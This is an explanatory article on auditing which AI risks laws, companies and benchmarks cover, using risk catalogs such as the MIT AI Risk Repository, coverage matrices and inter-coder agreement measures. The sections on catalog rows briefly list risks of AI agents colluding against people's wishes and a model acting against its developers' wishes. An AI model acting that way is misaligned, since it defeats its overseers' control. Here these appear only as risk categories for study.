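# Gap Analyses of AI Risk: Comparing Risk Catalogs with What Institutions Cover

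## How a gap analysis of AI risk works

A gap analysis of AI risk, or coverage audit, compares a list of harms that artificial intelligence might cause with those that a set of institutions addresses, and reports the harms that few or none address. The institutions may be legislatures, regulators, companies, or the people who test AI models and fund research. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which worked with researchers at MIT on one of the largest of these studies, describes the aim as helping people identify "which risks and mitigations are addressed or neglected." A mitigation is a measure meant to make a risk less likely or less harmful.

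Gap analysis of AI risk resembles older methods, such as the "evidence and gap maps" that researchers make in international development. *The strategic use of evidence and gap maps to build evidence architecture* (White, 2021) describes these maps as tables with interventions down one side, outcomes along the other, and existing studies in the cells. To make one, researchers set the scope, search systematically for studies, have two people screen and code each study, and report the totals. A funder who sees an empty cell can then commission a study to fill it.

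AI risk audits use the same kind of table. The reader of an audit wants to know whether anyone is protecting people from a risk, but an empty cell means only that a document does not discuss it. White's map does not have this problem, because an empty cell there means that the search found no study, which is what the funder wanted to know.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor first chooses a risk catalog, an organized list of risks with definitions. Many recent audits use the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into 24 categories called subdomains. Others take their list from a regulation. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the model capabilities and tendencies named in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

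The analyst then chooses a corpus, the set of documents to examine. Several audits draw on AGORA, Georgetown's archive of AI laws, bills, standards and similar texts. AGORA includes documents that directly and substantively address AI and typically leaves out general laws that apply to AI but are not about it. Most of the documents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's map of the archive come from the United States.

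A coder, either a person or a language model, then scores every document on every risk. The result is the coverage matrix, with risks on one side, documents on the other and a score in each cell. The coder follows written rules, the rubric. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, a study of 684 federal documents, used a rubric with three scores:

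- 1 if the document does not mention the risk;
- 2 for a brief mention, a few sentences at most, with no specific measures;
- 3 if the document sets out measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

Other rubrics define their levels differently. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) has five levels, from no consideration of a risk to a comprehensive framework for managing it. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reserves the top score for provisions backed by enforcement, such as audits, penalties or licensing. A company's detailed but voluntary safety policy could therefore get the top score under Hung and colleagues' rubric but not under the forum post's.

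The auditor adds up the scores for each risk and compares the totals with a standard of need, because a low total matters only if the risk needs more coverage. Hung and colleagues took their standard from a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered the same questions over three anonymous rounds. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the share of US state committee reports that mention a risk with the share of sources in the MIT repository that mention it. This standard is weaker because it measures how often researchers write about a risk, not how much harm the risk could do. Bench-2-CoP uses its catalog as the standard, so a capability counts as a gap if the Code lists it but no test question covers it.

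The last step is to conclude that a risk is neglected, meaning that it gets less attention than its importance and the usefulness of further work would justify.

### A small matrix worked by hand

Two measures do most of the adding up. Breadth is the share of the corpus that mentions a risk at all. Depth is the share of those mentioning documents that treat it in detail. With the three-score rubric:

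breadth = (documents scoring 2 or 3) ÷ (all documents)

depth = (documents scoring 3) ÷ (documents scoring 2 or 3)

Suppose a coder has scored five invented documents, A to E, on four risks.

| Risk | A | B | C | D | E | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5/5 = 100% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Fraud using AI | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3/5 = 60% | 2/3 = 67% |
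| Toxic content | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 = 20% | 1/1 = 100% |
| Failures among interacting AI agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0/5 = 0% | 0/0, undefined |

For example, documents A, C and D mention fraud, so its breadth is three out of five. Only A and D cover it in detail, so its depth is two out of three.

Security flaws rank first by breadth, followed by fraud and then toxic content, but the order is reversed by depth. The same thing happens with real documents. Hung and colleagues found that 332 of their 684 documents (49%) mentioned security flaws, but only 73 of those (22%) discussed them in detail. Toxic content appeared in just 38 documents (6%), and 17 of those (45%) discussed it in detail.

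A single score can change depth sharply when few documents mention a risk. If the coder had given document B a 2 for toxic content, the depth for that risk would have dropped from 100% to 0%. Hung and colleagues advise caution with such figures and flag every risk that 34 or fewer documents mention.

Multiplying breadth by depth gives a third measure, the share of the whole corpus that treats a risk in detail. In the invented matrix, that share is 20% for security flaws, 40% for fraud, 20% for toxic content and zero for interacting agents, so fraud now ranks first.

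The choice of coverage measure also affects the comparison with need. Suppose a panel of experts rates the seriousness of each risk from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap is the rescaled rating minus the coverage.

| Risk | Panel's rating | Rescaled | Gap using breadth | Gap using detailed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 4 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
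| Fraud using AI | 3 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Toxic content | 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Failures among interacting AI agents | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An auditor who uses breadth will report interacting agents as the largest gap and security flaws as the best-covered of the four risks. An auditor who uses detailed coverage, with the same scores and panel, will report security flaws as the largest gap. Hung and colleagues do a similar subtraction for sectors of the economy, and they warn that an expert rating and a share of documents are different kinds of quantity. The result can rank gaps but cannot measure their size, and even the ranking depends on whether the auditor uses breadth or detailed coverage.

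### Mentions, measures and effects

An audit can count mentions, measures and effects. A mention is a passage that recognizes a risk. A measure is something an institution does or requires to reduce the risk, such as a rule, test, control or budget. An effect is a change in the harm compared with what would have happened without the measure.

Most audits count mentions, largely because they are easy to count from the text alone. In *Unmitigated?*, a study of 200 of the world's largest companies, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) counted any public statement recognizing a risk, whether or not the company described a response. They had also planned to link each company's measures to the risks those measures address, but gave up because companies rarely wrote in enough detail. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure, but they seldom tied it to a particular risk.

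Institutions can mention a risk far more often than they disclose anything substantive about it. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages about AI in the annual reports of UK listed companies. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% had disclosure rated substantive, which meant describing a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. The rule is strict because each report gets the rating that most of its risk passages received, so one substantive passage among several vague ones does not raise it. Even so, the rule alone probably doesn't explain a nearly tenfold difference.

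Hung and colleagues' depth score partly accounts for measures, because a document must describe procedures to score 3. But it misses measures that do not name the risk they reduce. For example, a document gets no credit on "governance failure" for setting up an oversight body unless it also explains how oversight might fail. This rule makes sense for counting mentions, but it means a law could reduce a risk and still score 1 on it.

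A few audits look at measures directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published safety policies of 12 AI developers on measures such as risk committees and internal audits, and the median score for risk governance is 20%. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) maps OpenAI's policy to the 24 MIT subdomains, then examines what the wording commits the company to do. It concludes that the policy does not guarantee any risk mitigation. Both studies still assess only written commitments. The top score in *Most AI governance doesn't govern* also reflects intent rather than efficacy, according to its author, and only 2% of cells reach it when the risks are grouped into eight domains.

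None of these audits measures an effect on harm, which would require data on harm and something to compare it with. Saeri and colleagues cite an example from climate policy, where listed companies in the United Kingdom cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the country required them to report emissions. For many of the risks in an AI catalog, nobody has a similar record of harms over time. Annual reports will not provide one, since Jaworski and Sutton found that only seven of 9,821 disclosed a harm caused by AI.

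Conservationists have met the same problem with nature reserves. CBD's *Protected Areas*, guidance under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, lists three kinds of gap: species that live in no reserve, species whose needs the reserves do not meet, and reserves that are poorly managed. Laying a map of reserves over a map of species reveals only the first kind. An audit of which risks institutions mention is limited in much the same way, because it can find risks that no institution mentions but can't show whether the others are handled well.

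### What counts as a document

The word "document" covers very different objects, depending on whom the audit examines.

- **Legislatures:** a bill, a statute or a committee report. *Regulating AI* uses committee reports from US states.
- **Agencies:** an executive order, a regulation or a piece of guidance, the kinds of text that AGORA collects.
- **Companies:** an annual report, a published policy or a web page. Saeri and colleagues gathered 539 of these.
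- **Evaluators:** a single test question. Prandi and colleagues classified 194,955 of them, from six benchmarks (standard sets of questions for testing AI models).
- **Funders:** a notice inviting grant applications. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) draws on 40,514 notices from US federal agencies, though it looks for policies on AI and does not score a catalog of risks.

What a percentage means depends on the unit being counted. Saeri and colleagues count each company once, however much it publishes. Jaworski and Sutton count each filed report, and some companies file several versions, so their 1,561 documents for 2025 come from 884 companies. They found that this makes little difference to their main figures for that year. The effect can be severe when the unit is a test question. Two of the six benchmarks supply 89% of the questions that Prandi and colleagues classified, so a simple share of all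 questions would mostly describe those two.

### From a low count to neglect

Hung and colleagues found that 9 of their 684 documents mention risks from interacting AI agents. They present the low count as a reason to investigate, and do not conclude that the government neglects these risks. A reader who wants to draw that conclusion has to make seven assumptions. The reader can test assumptions 1 to 4 by reading more, but testing 5 to 7 requires evidence from outside the documents.

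1. **The catalog draws the risk's borders in a sensible place.** A bill about automated trading systems that set each other off might end up under "lack of robustness". Splitting one category into two can also make both look rare.
2. **The corpus contains the documents where institutions would deal with the risk.** General financial law might already restrain those trading systems, and AGORA would typically leave it out. Hung and colleagues make this point about finance and health care, two heavily regulated sectors that come out of their study with the largest gaps.
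3. **The coder recognized the risk wherever it appeared.** A legislator may describe the danger without using the catalog's words. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose language model produced these scores, calls its patterns indicative and says that systematic validation is still under way.
4. **Each document deserves equal weight.** In the federal study a narrow bill counts as much as a major executive action, and proposals count alongside enacted laws. One strong statute may do more than fifty passing mentions.
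5. **Silence means inaction.** Saeri and colleagues note that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, for instance to keep a competitive advantage.
6. **The standard of need is right.** If the experts overrate the danger from interacting agents, nine documents may be plenty.
7. **More work by these institutions would help, and nobody else is already doing it.** Some risks call for engineering more than legislation. Engineers who were already solving the problem would not appear in an archive of federal documents.

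## The risk catalog and what it cannot show

The risk catalog supplies the rows of the coverage matrix, so the choice of catalog partly determines the result before anyone reads a document. The auditor gets a single count for two risks that share a row, and no count for a risk that has no row. The finished matrix doesn't show that such a risk was left out.

The team behind the MIT AI Risk Repository intended it for audits from the start. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, team member Neil Thompson describes it as a checklist for finding shortcomings in how organizations respond to AI risk. The team also warned that the list might lack emerging risks, risks specific to one field, and risks they missed because of their own biases.

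### How researchers built the MIT repository

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected existing "frameworks", their term for documents that list AI risks. They copied out every risk and sorted the results, so the repository could not include a risk that no framework had listed.

They began on April 4, 2024, by searching Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. They looked for works that combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk" or "harm." Two researchers screened the results with software that learns from each decision and moves likely papers up the queue. The software ranked one of four papers they already knew to be relevant several thousand places down the queue, until they switched to another model, which ranked it in the first two. The database search yielded 21 of the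 original 43 frameworks. Citations led to 13 more, and experts recommended the other nine.

The team left out frameworks that were not in English or that covered only one industry, place or type of risk. These rules kept the work manageable, but they also mean that new risks enter the catalog later, because specialists may describe a danger years before anyone puts it in a general list.

The researchers recorded each risk in its source's own words, so a risk that ten frameworks list has at least ten entries. The first 43 frameworks produced about 770 entries. The 2026 version has 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks, but far fewer distinct risks.

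The team then sorted the entries in two ways. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. For example, using AI to make a biological weapon would be classified as a human, intentional, post-deployment risk. Of the entries, 62% concern the period after deployment and 13% the period before it. The rest cover both or do not specify a time.

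The domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of harm, and audits use its categories as rows. The team started from a 2022 list by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which grouped 20 risks from language models into six areas. One researcher tried to sort 100 entries into this list and noted which ones did not fit. The most common of these concerned failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on those systems, and races between developers, so the team added a seventh domain and several new subdomains. The researcher repeated the exercise with another 100 entries and then with the remaining 577. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that starting from an existing list imposes a particular view on everything sorted into it.

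### What the average framework covers

For each of the seven domains, the table shows the share of frameworks that Slattery and colleagues found to cover it, and its most and least covered subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Frameworks covering any part | Most covered subdomain | Least covered subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 70% | Unfair discrimination, 63% | Unequal performance across groups, 16% |
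| Privacy and security | 2 | 67% | Loss of privacy, 56% | Security flaws and attacks, 34% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 47% | False or misleading information, 37% | Loss of a shared reality, 16% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 73% | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, 60% | Fraud and targeted manipulation, 37% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 52% | Loss of human agency, 34% | Overreliance and unsafe use, 33% |
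| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | 77% | Inequality and worse jobs, 44% | Competitive dynamics, 21% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 78% | Lack of capability or robustness, 56% | AI welfare and rights, 3% |

No framework covers all 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues report that frameworks cover an average of eight, or one-third, with a range from 1 to 20. Their results for individual frameworks support this, with an average of 8.4 subdomains, or 35%, across the 72 frameworks they could sort.

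This was an early gap analysis of frameworks, and the researchers suggest that such partial lists could leave significant gaps in how organizations assess risk. A catalog can also have a low total because its subject is narrow. One report, for example, covers a single subdomain because it is entirely about interacting AI agents. So the average shows that catalogs differ greatly, but it doesn't show that their authors neglected two-thirds of AI risk.

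The shares in the table also give extra weight to teams that publish often. Each framework counts separately, so three successive papers by the same Google DeepMind team count three times. The standard of need in *Regulating AI* therefore has the same problem. The repository does not record how likely or severe any risk is.

### Rival catalogs

Slattery and colleagues sorted several rival catalogs into MIT's subdomains, so we can compare the catalogs' sizes by counting the subdomains each one covers. This measure favors MIT's own list because it doesn't count finer distinctions within a subdomain.

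AIR 2024, by Zeng and colleagues, takes its categories from government regulations and company policies. It covers 11 of the 24 subdomains and none of the six in AI system safety. Its sources are a likely reason for these gaps, if governments and companies have mostly written rules about what people may do with AI.

IBM built its catalog for businesses that are deciding whether to deploy an AI system. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by whether they originate in a model's inputs, in running it, in its outputs, or in non-technical matters. A business can work through the list, plan for the risks that apply and document why the others do not. The catalog covers 16 subdomains, more than AIR 2024, but omits weapons and cyberattacks, AI systems that pursue their own goals, and the concentration of power.

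An auditor using the IBM catalog could therefore never report that a set of laws ignores AI-assisted weapons. An auditor using AIR 2024 could report that gap, but never that the laws ignore AI systems pursuing their own goals.

The coverage of other catalogs varies just as much with their purpose. AILuminate, a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, covers six subdomains. A catalog that Gipiškis and colleagues wrote to support technical standards covers 20, the most of any. Prandi and colleagues took only model capabilities and tendencies from the EU's Code of Practice, so their audit of benchmarks could not have found a gap in coverage of risks such as the environmental effects of data centers.

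An auditor can depend less on one catalog by comparing the same corpus with two and checking which gaps appear in both. This requires a mapping between the catalogs' entries. Bagehorn and colleagues have built free tools that link the entries of several catalogs, including MIT's and AIR 2024, but some of the links are loose. For example, the tools connect "hallucination," IBM's term for false output from a model, to "confabulation" in a US government framework and to "overreliance" in a list from the security group OWASP. Confabulation is an error by the model, whereas overreliance is a mistake by the user, and a law could address either one without the other.

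### How multi-agent risks got a row

The domain taxonomy originally had 23 subdomains, and none covered harm from AI systems interacting with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, February 2025) describes three ways such interactions can go wrong. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents can collude when people do not want them to. It also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, such as network effects and agents' inability to make credible commitments.

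Version 3 of MIT's repository, dated April 2025 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025), added a multi-agent subdomain that follows this report closely. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary of the changes by the law firm Burges Salmon, attributes the subdomain to recent research on complex interactions between agents.

An auditor using either of the 2024 versions could not have reported a gap in multi-agent risks, because neither version had a row for them. Hung and colleagues found that only nine of 684 federal documents mention multi-agent risks, but that finding depends on a row added about 17 months before they published.

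The MIT team's own results also depended on its categories. In the 2026 version, the researchers identify multi-agent risks and AI welfare as the two subjects that frameworks cover least. They could not have included multi-agent risks in that finding without a category for them.

Even that result may partly reflect when the row appeared. In Slattery and colleagues' results, only five frameworks, or 7%, have the multi-agent code, and all five entered the repository with version 3 or later. None of the 56 frameworks from 2024 has it. Perhaps none of them discusses the subject, or nobody recoded them after the category appeared. Slattery and colleagues cite two of the 56 in a sentence about agentic AI and multi-agent systems, which hints at the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the true share is higher than 7%.

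When someone adds a row to an audit, a coder must check the whole corpus for the new category before it can be compared with the old ones. Definitions can also change. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) describes the team's plan to revise its risk definitions as new frameworks came in. Two audits that both use "the MIT repository" may therefore have different rows, so auditors should name the version they used.

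### Three newer concerns against the 24 definitions

A catalog can include a risk without the results showing whether any document covers it. One newer concern is that AI systems will speed up AI research, so that capabilities advance faster than anyone can test or regulate them. A coder could put a passage about this under dangerous capabilities, because the MIT definition includes "AI development." But the same definition includes weapons development, cyber-offense, persuasion and several other abilities. A bill that requires developers to test whether a model can help make a weapon would count toward that row without addressing automated research. The concern also overlaps with competitive dynamics, which covers races between developers, and governance failure, which covers rules that fall behind the technology. All three rows could have reasonable counts even if no document in the corpus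 mentioned AI doing AI research.

Models that a company uses only internally are harder to place in the catalog. A developer's staff might rely on a powerful model for months before the public can use it. The catalog has rows for the possible harms: theft of the model, the model acting against its developers' wishes, and the company gaining too much power. But none of the 24 definitions distinguishes internal from public use. A law that applies only to products on the market could therefore get the same scores as one that also covers internal use.

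The causal taxonomy does not help much here. Slattery and colleagues take deployment to mean use by end users, not just by developers, so months of heavy internal use count as "pre-deployment," as do bugs that programmers introduce while building the model.

Emotional dependence on chatbots, by contrast, fits easily into the domain taxonomy, which sorts risks by type of harm. The definition of overreliance and unsafe use includes it by name, and the longer description gives the example of a person in a mental health crisis who seeks therapy from an AI system. Concerns about the speed of development or the place of use fit less well, because either could lead to several types of harm.

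### Splitting and merging categories

The size of a category affects its count even when everyone agrees on what belongs in it. If an auditor merges several rows, the number of documents that mention at least one of the risks must fall within these limits:

largest single count ≤ merged count ≤ sum of the counts

The merged count is at its lower limit if every document that mentions a rarer risk also mentions the most common one, and at its upper limit if no document mentions more than one of these risks.

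Hung and colleagues studied 684 federal documents and found power centralization in 21, inequality and worse jobs in 36, the devaluation of human effort in 16, and environmental harm in 38. In separate rows, all four risks look rare, with none in more than 6% of the documents. A single row for "social and environmental harms" would cover between 38 and 111 documents (6% to 16%), depending on how many mention more than one of the four. At the upper end, an auditor might no longer report a gap, even though the documents would be the same.

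The effect is large in the MIT results, where the overlap is known. Each of the six socioeconomic and environmental subdomains appears in 21% to 44% of frameworks, but 77% of frameworks cover at least one of them. AI system safety is the best covered of the seven domains, at 78%, but it contains the two least covered subdomains, which the domain total doesn't show.

Splitting a category has the opposite effect. The security flaws category, which 332 of the federal documents mention, includes poisoned training data, stolen models, vulnerable hardware, and prompts that trick a model into unsafe behavior. If each of these four had its own row, each row would have at most 332 documents, and probably far fewer.

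A reasonable rule is to separate two risks when different measures would reduce them. Competition law might limit the concentration of power but would do little about emissions from data centers, so these risks belong in separate rows. By the same rule, the MIT subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm is too broad. It combines malware with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so a bill that addresses only military drones could make the whole row count as covered. Autonomous weapons had a separate row in the second draft of the taxonomy but not in the third. An auditor who can't settle such questions can at least report results at both the domain and subdomain levels, as Slattery and colleagues do.

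### Ways to test whether a catalog is complete

New sources should add little to a nearly complete catalog. The dates and additions below come from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The entry counts are rough and add up to somewhat more than the 1,725 in the 2026 paper.

| Version | Frameworks added | Entries added | Entries per framework | Subdomains after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 18 | 23 |
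| 2, December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | 23 | 23 |
| 3, April 2025 | 9 | about 600 | 67 | 24 |
| 4, December 2025 | 9 | about 200 | 22 | 24 |

The number of entries per framework has not fallen, but this is weak evidence about completeness because many entries repeat risks already in the database. The last column is more encouraging, since 31 additional frameworks led to only one new subdomain. However, the researchers can avoid adding a subdomain by placing a risk in an existing one that fits it poorly. For example, the repository includes a 2023 paper by Coghlan on harm to nonhuman animals from AI, which the team placed only under environmental harm, a subdomain defined in terms of energy use, materials and carbon emissions. An audit could therefore count a rule on data center electricity as coverage of the only subdomain that includes harm to animals.

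Slattery and colleagues assigned 1,506 of the 1,725 entries to the domain taxonomy. The 219 entries without a category, or 13%, may be more revealing. Some may be too vague to classify, and others may be risks that the taxonomy lacks. Someone could read all 219 in a day or two and find out which.

Incident records offer a way to check the catalog that does not depend on what framework authors thought of. MIT has tried this indirectly. Two of the nine frameworks in version 4 are based on incidents: Li and colleagues analyzed 499 involving generative AI, and Stanley and Lettie analyzed 135 involving chatbots. Their categories fit into the existing 24 subdomains, which is mild evidence that the taxonomy covers the harms people have already reported, but not that it covers harms that have yet to occur. Neither framework has an entry under multi-agent risks or AI systems pursuing their own goals,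 so a catalog built from these incidents alone would have omitted both. A more direct test would be to classify individual incidents and report the share that fits no subdomain.

Expert review has been the main source of additions since 2024 because the team has not repeated its original database search. Between March and December 2025, nine of the 78 recommended documents met the inclusion criteria, compared with 22 of 44 in the previous ten months. The drop may mean that few general frameworks are left to find, or that people are now recommending more specialized work, which the criteria exclude. Because the team asked experts for missing documents, an expert who knew of a danger that no framework lists would have had no document to recommend.

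The categories themselves have had less review. Four experts and potential users commented on the causal taxonomy, while the comments on the domain taxonomy came from the paper's co-authors. A stronger test would be to ask outside specialists to list the risks that worry them before they see the 24 subdomains, and then check which of those risks fit none of the subdomains.

Auditors can also test a catalog as they use it by adding an "other" row for every risk in the corpus that fits nowhere else. Two such risks turned up in a matrix of 21 governance instruments. This takes almost no extra work, but it catches only risks that some document in the corpus mentions. Auditors have to find the most neglected risks, those missing from both the catalog and the documents, some other way.

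## Matching documents to risk categories and measuring agreement between coders

A coder has to decide which of the catalog's risks each document addresses. This is easy when a law names the risk, but harder when the law uses none of the catalog's terms and still requires something that would reduce the risk.

### Coding one clause

*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical device rule that requires clinical testing to show that the device "performs as intended under anticipated conditions of use," including when it looks for gastrointestinal lesions, and to evaluate "all adverse events." AGORA's annotators would label this clause as addressing harm to physical health. The clause contains none of the keywords listed for that category, such as "injury" or "disease," so the annotator has to know that an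 adverse event is harm to a patient.

Suppose two coders score the same clause on MIT's 24 subdomains, using the three-score rubric from the federal study.

1. They check that the clause counts. AGORA's annotators consider only operative text, which excludes background such as a bill's statement of findings. This clause says what testing "must" show, so both coders continue.
2. They look for a row. MIT has no row for physical injury. The closest is lack of capability or robustness, which covers systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions. One coder might also mark overreliance and unsafe use, because that definition mentions medical emergencies. The other might object that the clause doesn't discuss how doctors use the device.
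3. They decide whether the clause addresses the risk. Hung and colleagues count a document only if it addresses "the *risk* itself." The first coder reasons that nobody would demand proof that a device works unless it might fail. The second sees no description of a failure and gives a 1.
4. They choose between 2 and 3. The clause is one sentence long, which suggests a 2. But a 2 is for mentions without specific measures, and this clause requires a specific test. A 3 calls for clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. The clause fits neither score well.

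Careful coders could therefore disagree on whether this clause scores 1, 2 or 3. The choice between 1 and 2 affects breadth, and the choice between 2 and 3 affects depth.

Coders can also agree that a clause matters but disagree about which risk category it belongs in. Another of AGORA's examples bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had a bias audit in the past year. This clause could go under unfair discrimination, unequal performance across groups, or both. Mistakes in the written definitions add to the problem. In the appendix to Hung and colleagues' study, the definitions for the "fraud" and "cyberattacks and weapons" categories are swapped, so anyone who recoded the documents from that table would put malware under fraud.

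### Kinds of match

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories or provisions of one document to those of another. Bagehorn and colleagues store the links between IBM's risk catalog and others in the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings, a format that can record the kind of match for each link. The table shows the usual kinds of match, with invented provisions matched to MIT's category for environmental harm.

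| Match | How the provision compares with the category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same meaning | Limits on the energy use, materials and carbon emissions of AI hardware |
| Close | Nearly the same meaning | A duty to report AI's "environmental footprint" |
| Broader | Includes the category and more | A duty to assess all of AI's effects on society |
| Narrower | Includes part of the category | A cap on data center electricity |
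| Related | Different subject, but connected | Protection from higher power bills near data centers |
| None | No connection | A duty to label AI-generated images |

Suppose 20 documents match the category: two exactly, three closely, four with broader provisions, five with narrower ones, and six with related ones. An auditor who counts every match as coverage reports 20 documents, while one who counts only exact and close matches reports five. The other 15 documents may leave some or all of the category uncovered. The five narrower provisions might all concern electricity and omit carbon emissions from making the hardware. A company might meet a broad duty to assess social effects without considering the environment. The related provisions protect household budgets and may do nothing for the environment.

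Many published crosswalks don't record how the entries they link are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a link between one standard's "Identity Governance" control and another's "Account Management." A reader can't tell whether the two are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one is a prerequisite for the other. The guidance recommends deciding what a crosswalk is for, then choosing a set of relationships that suits that purpose, before comparing entries.

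Assigning each provision to only one category can make a document appear to omit a topic it covers. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) used a language model to assign each activity in AI safety documents to one of 15 categories. One activity was the UK AI Security Institute's work with partners across government to turn research into standards and protocols, and to bring AI developers and international actors together around them. The model put it under policy and governance frameworks, so it did not count toward international coordination. The method gives two documents a similarity score of zero in any category where either has no activity, so a single debatable classification can produce a zero.

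### Passages, sections, documents and institutions

The coder also needs a unit of text to score. AGORA's annotators read a whole document and apply a category if it fits any part of it. But they split large laws that cover mixed subjects, such as the annual US defense authorization act, into separate documents. Some of the 684 "documents" in the federal study are therefore single sections, such as section 4 of the Countering Human Trafficking Act of 2021.

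Larger units tend to produce higher breadth because each one contains more text that could mention a risk. If three of an act's ten sections mention fraud, breadth is 30% by section but 100% by document. Scoring by institution can raise breadth further, since one sentence on a company's website can count as coverage for the whole company. That is reasonable for checking whether the company has ever acknowledged the risk, but not for measuring how consistently it does so.

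Larger units can also hide disagreement. Two coders might both mark an act as covering fraud, one because of section 3 and the other because of section 8. Their scores match even if each would reject the other's evidence.

Coding passages is more precise than coding whole documents, but a coder who reads a passage alone may miss a definition elsewhere in the law that changes its meaning. If coders also choose where passages start and end, they can disagree about that too. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, lists such segmentation among the tasks that have made agreement harder to measure. A practical compromise is to score the whole document but record the passage that justifies each score. Others can then check the evidence and recount by section or institution.

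### Why 97% agreement can be poor

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cells that two coders score the same way. It can mislead in a coverage matrix because most cells are blank, and two coders can agree on the blanks without being able to recognize a risk. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical reference, gives the formula:

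kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders score 1,000 cells as covered or blank. Both mark 10 cells as covered, each marks 15 that the other does not, and both leave 960 blank.

- Observed agreement is (10 + 960) ÷ 1,000 = 0.97.
- Each coder marks 25 cells, or 2.5%. If they chose those cells at random, both would mark a given cell with probability 0.025 × 0.025, and both would leave it blank with probability 0.975 × 0.975. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.951.
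- Kappa is (0.97 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.38.

Values above 0.6 are generally considered acceptable, according to the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, so 0.38 is poor. It reflects a real problem, because each coder marked only 10 of the 25 cells the other marked, or 40%. Random marking would produce 95.1% agreement, so the coders could improve on chance by at most 4.9 percentage points, and they improved on it by 1.9. According to the online guide *Inter rater reliability*, Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990 as the first of two kappa "paradoxes."

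Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 are also common. Alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of coders and with missing scores, and it can treat a disagreement between 1 and 3 as worse than one between 1 and 2, which suits a three-score rubric. But it does not remove the effect of rare categories. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of cells that the coders mark as covered. This estimate is small for a rare category, so AC1 stays high.

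The table applies all three measures to the example and to two variations on it.

| Both mark as covered | Only one marks as covered | Both leave blank | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 960 | 97% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 30 | 970 | 97% | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| 485 | 30 | 485 | 97% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

In the second row, the coders never agree that a cell is covered, yet AC1 is still 0.97. AC1 is a fair summary of agreement across the whole matrix, but it can't show whether coders recognize a rare risk. Kappa is more useful for that, and the share of marked cells that the other coder confirms is easier to interpret than either AC1 or kappa.

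The choice of agreement measure matters much less for common categories. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), pairs of coders judged whether news articles concerned uncertainty about economic policy, and 61% of the articles did. The coders agreed 87.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74 and an AC1 of 0.76.

### How well human coders agree

AGORA has one of the more careful coding procedures in AI policy. One annotator reads each document and decides which of 77 categories apply. A second annotator, the validator, reviews the full document, and the two discuss any disagreements. Staff alternate between the roles, and project leaders settle the hard cases.

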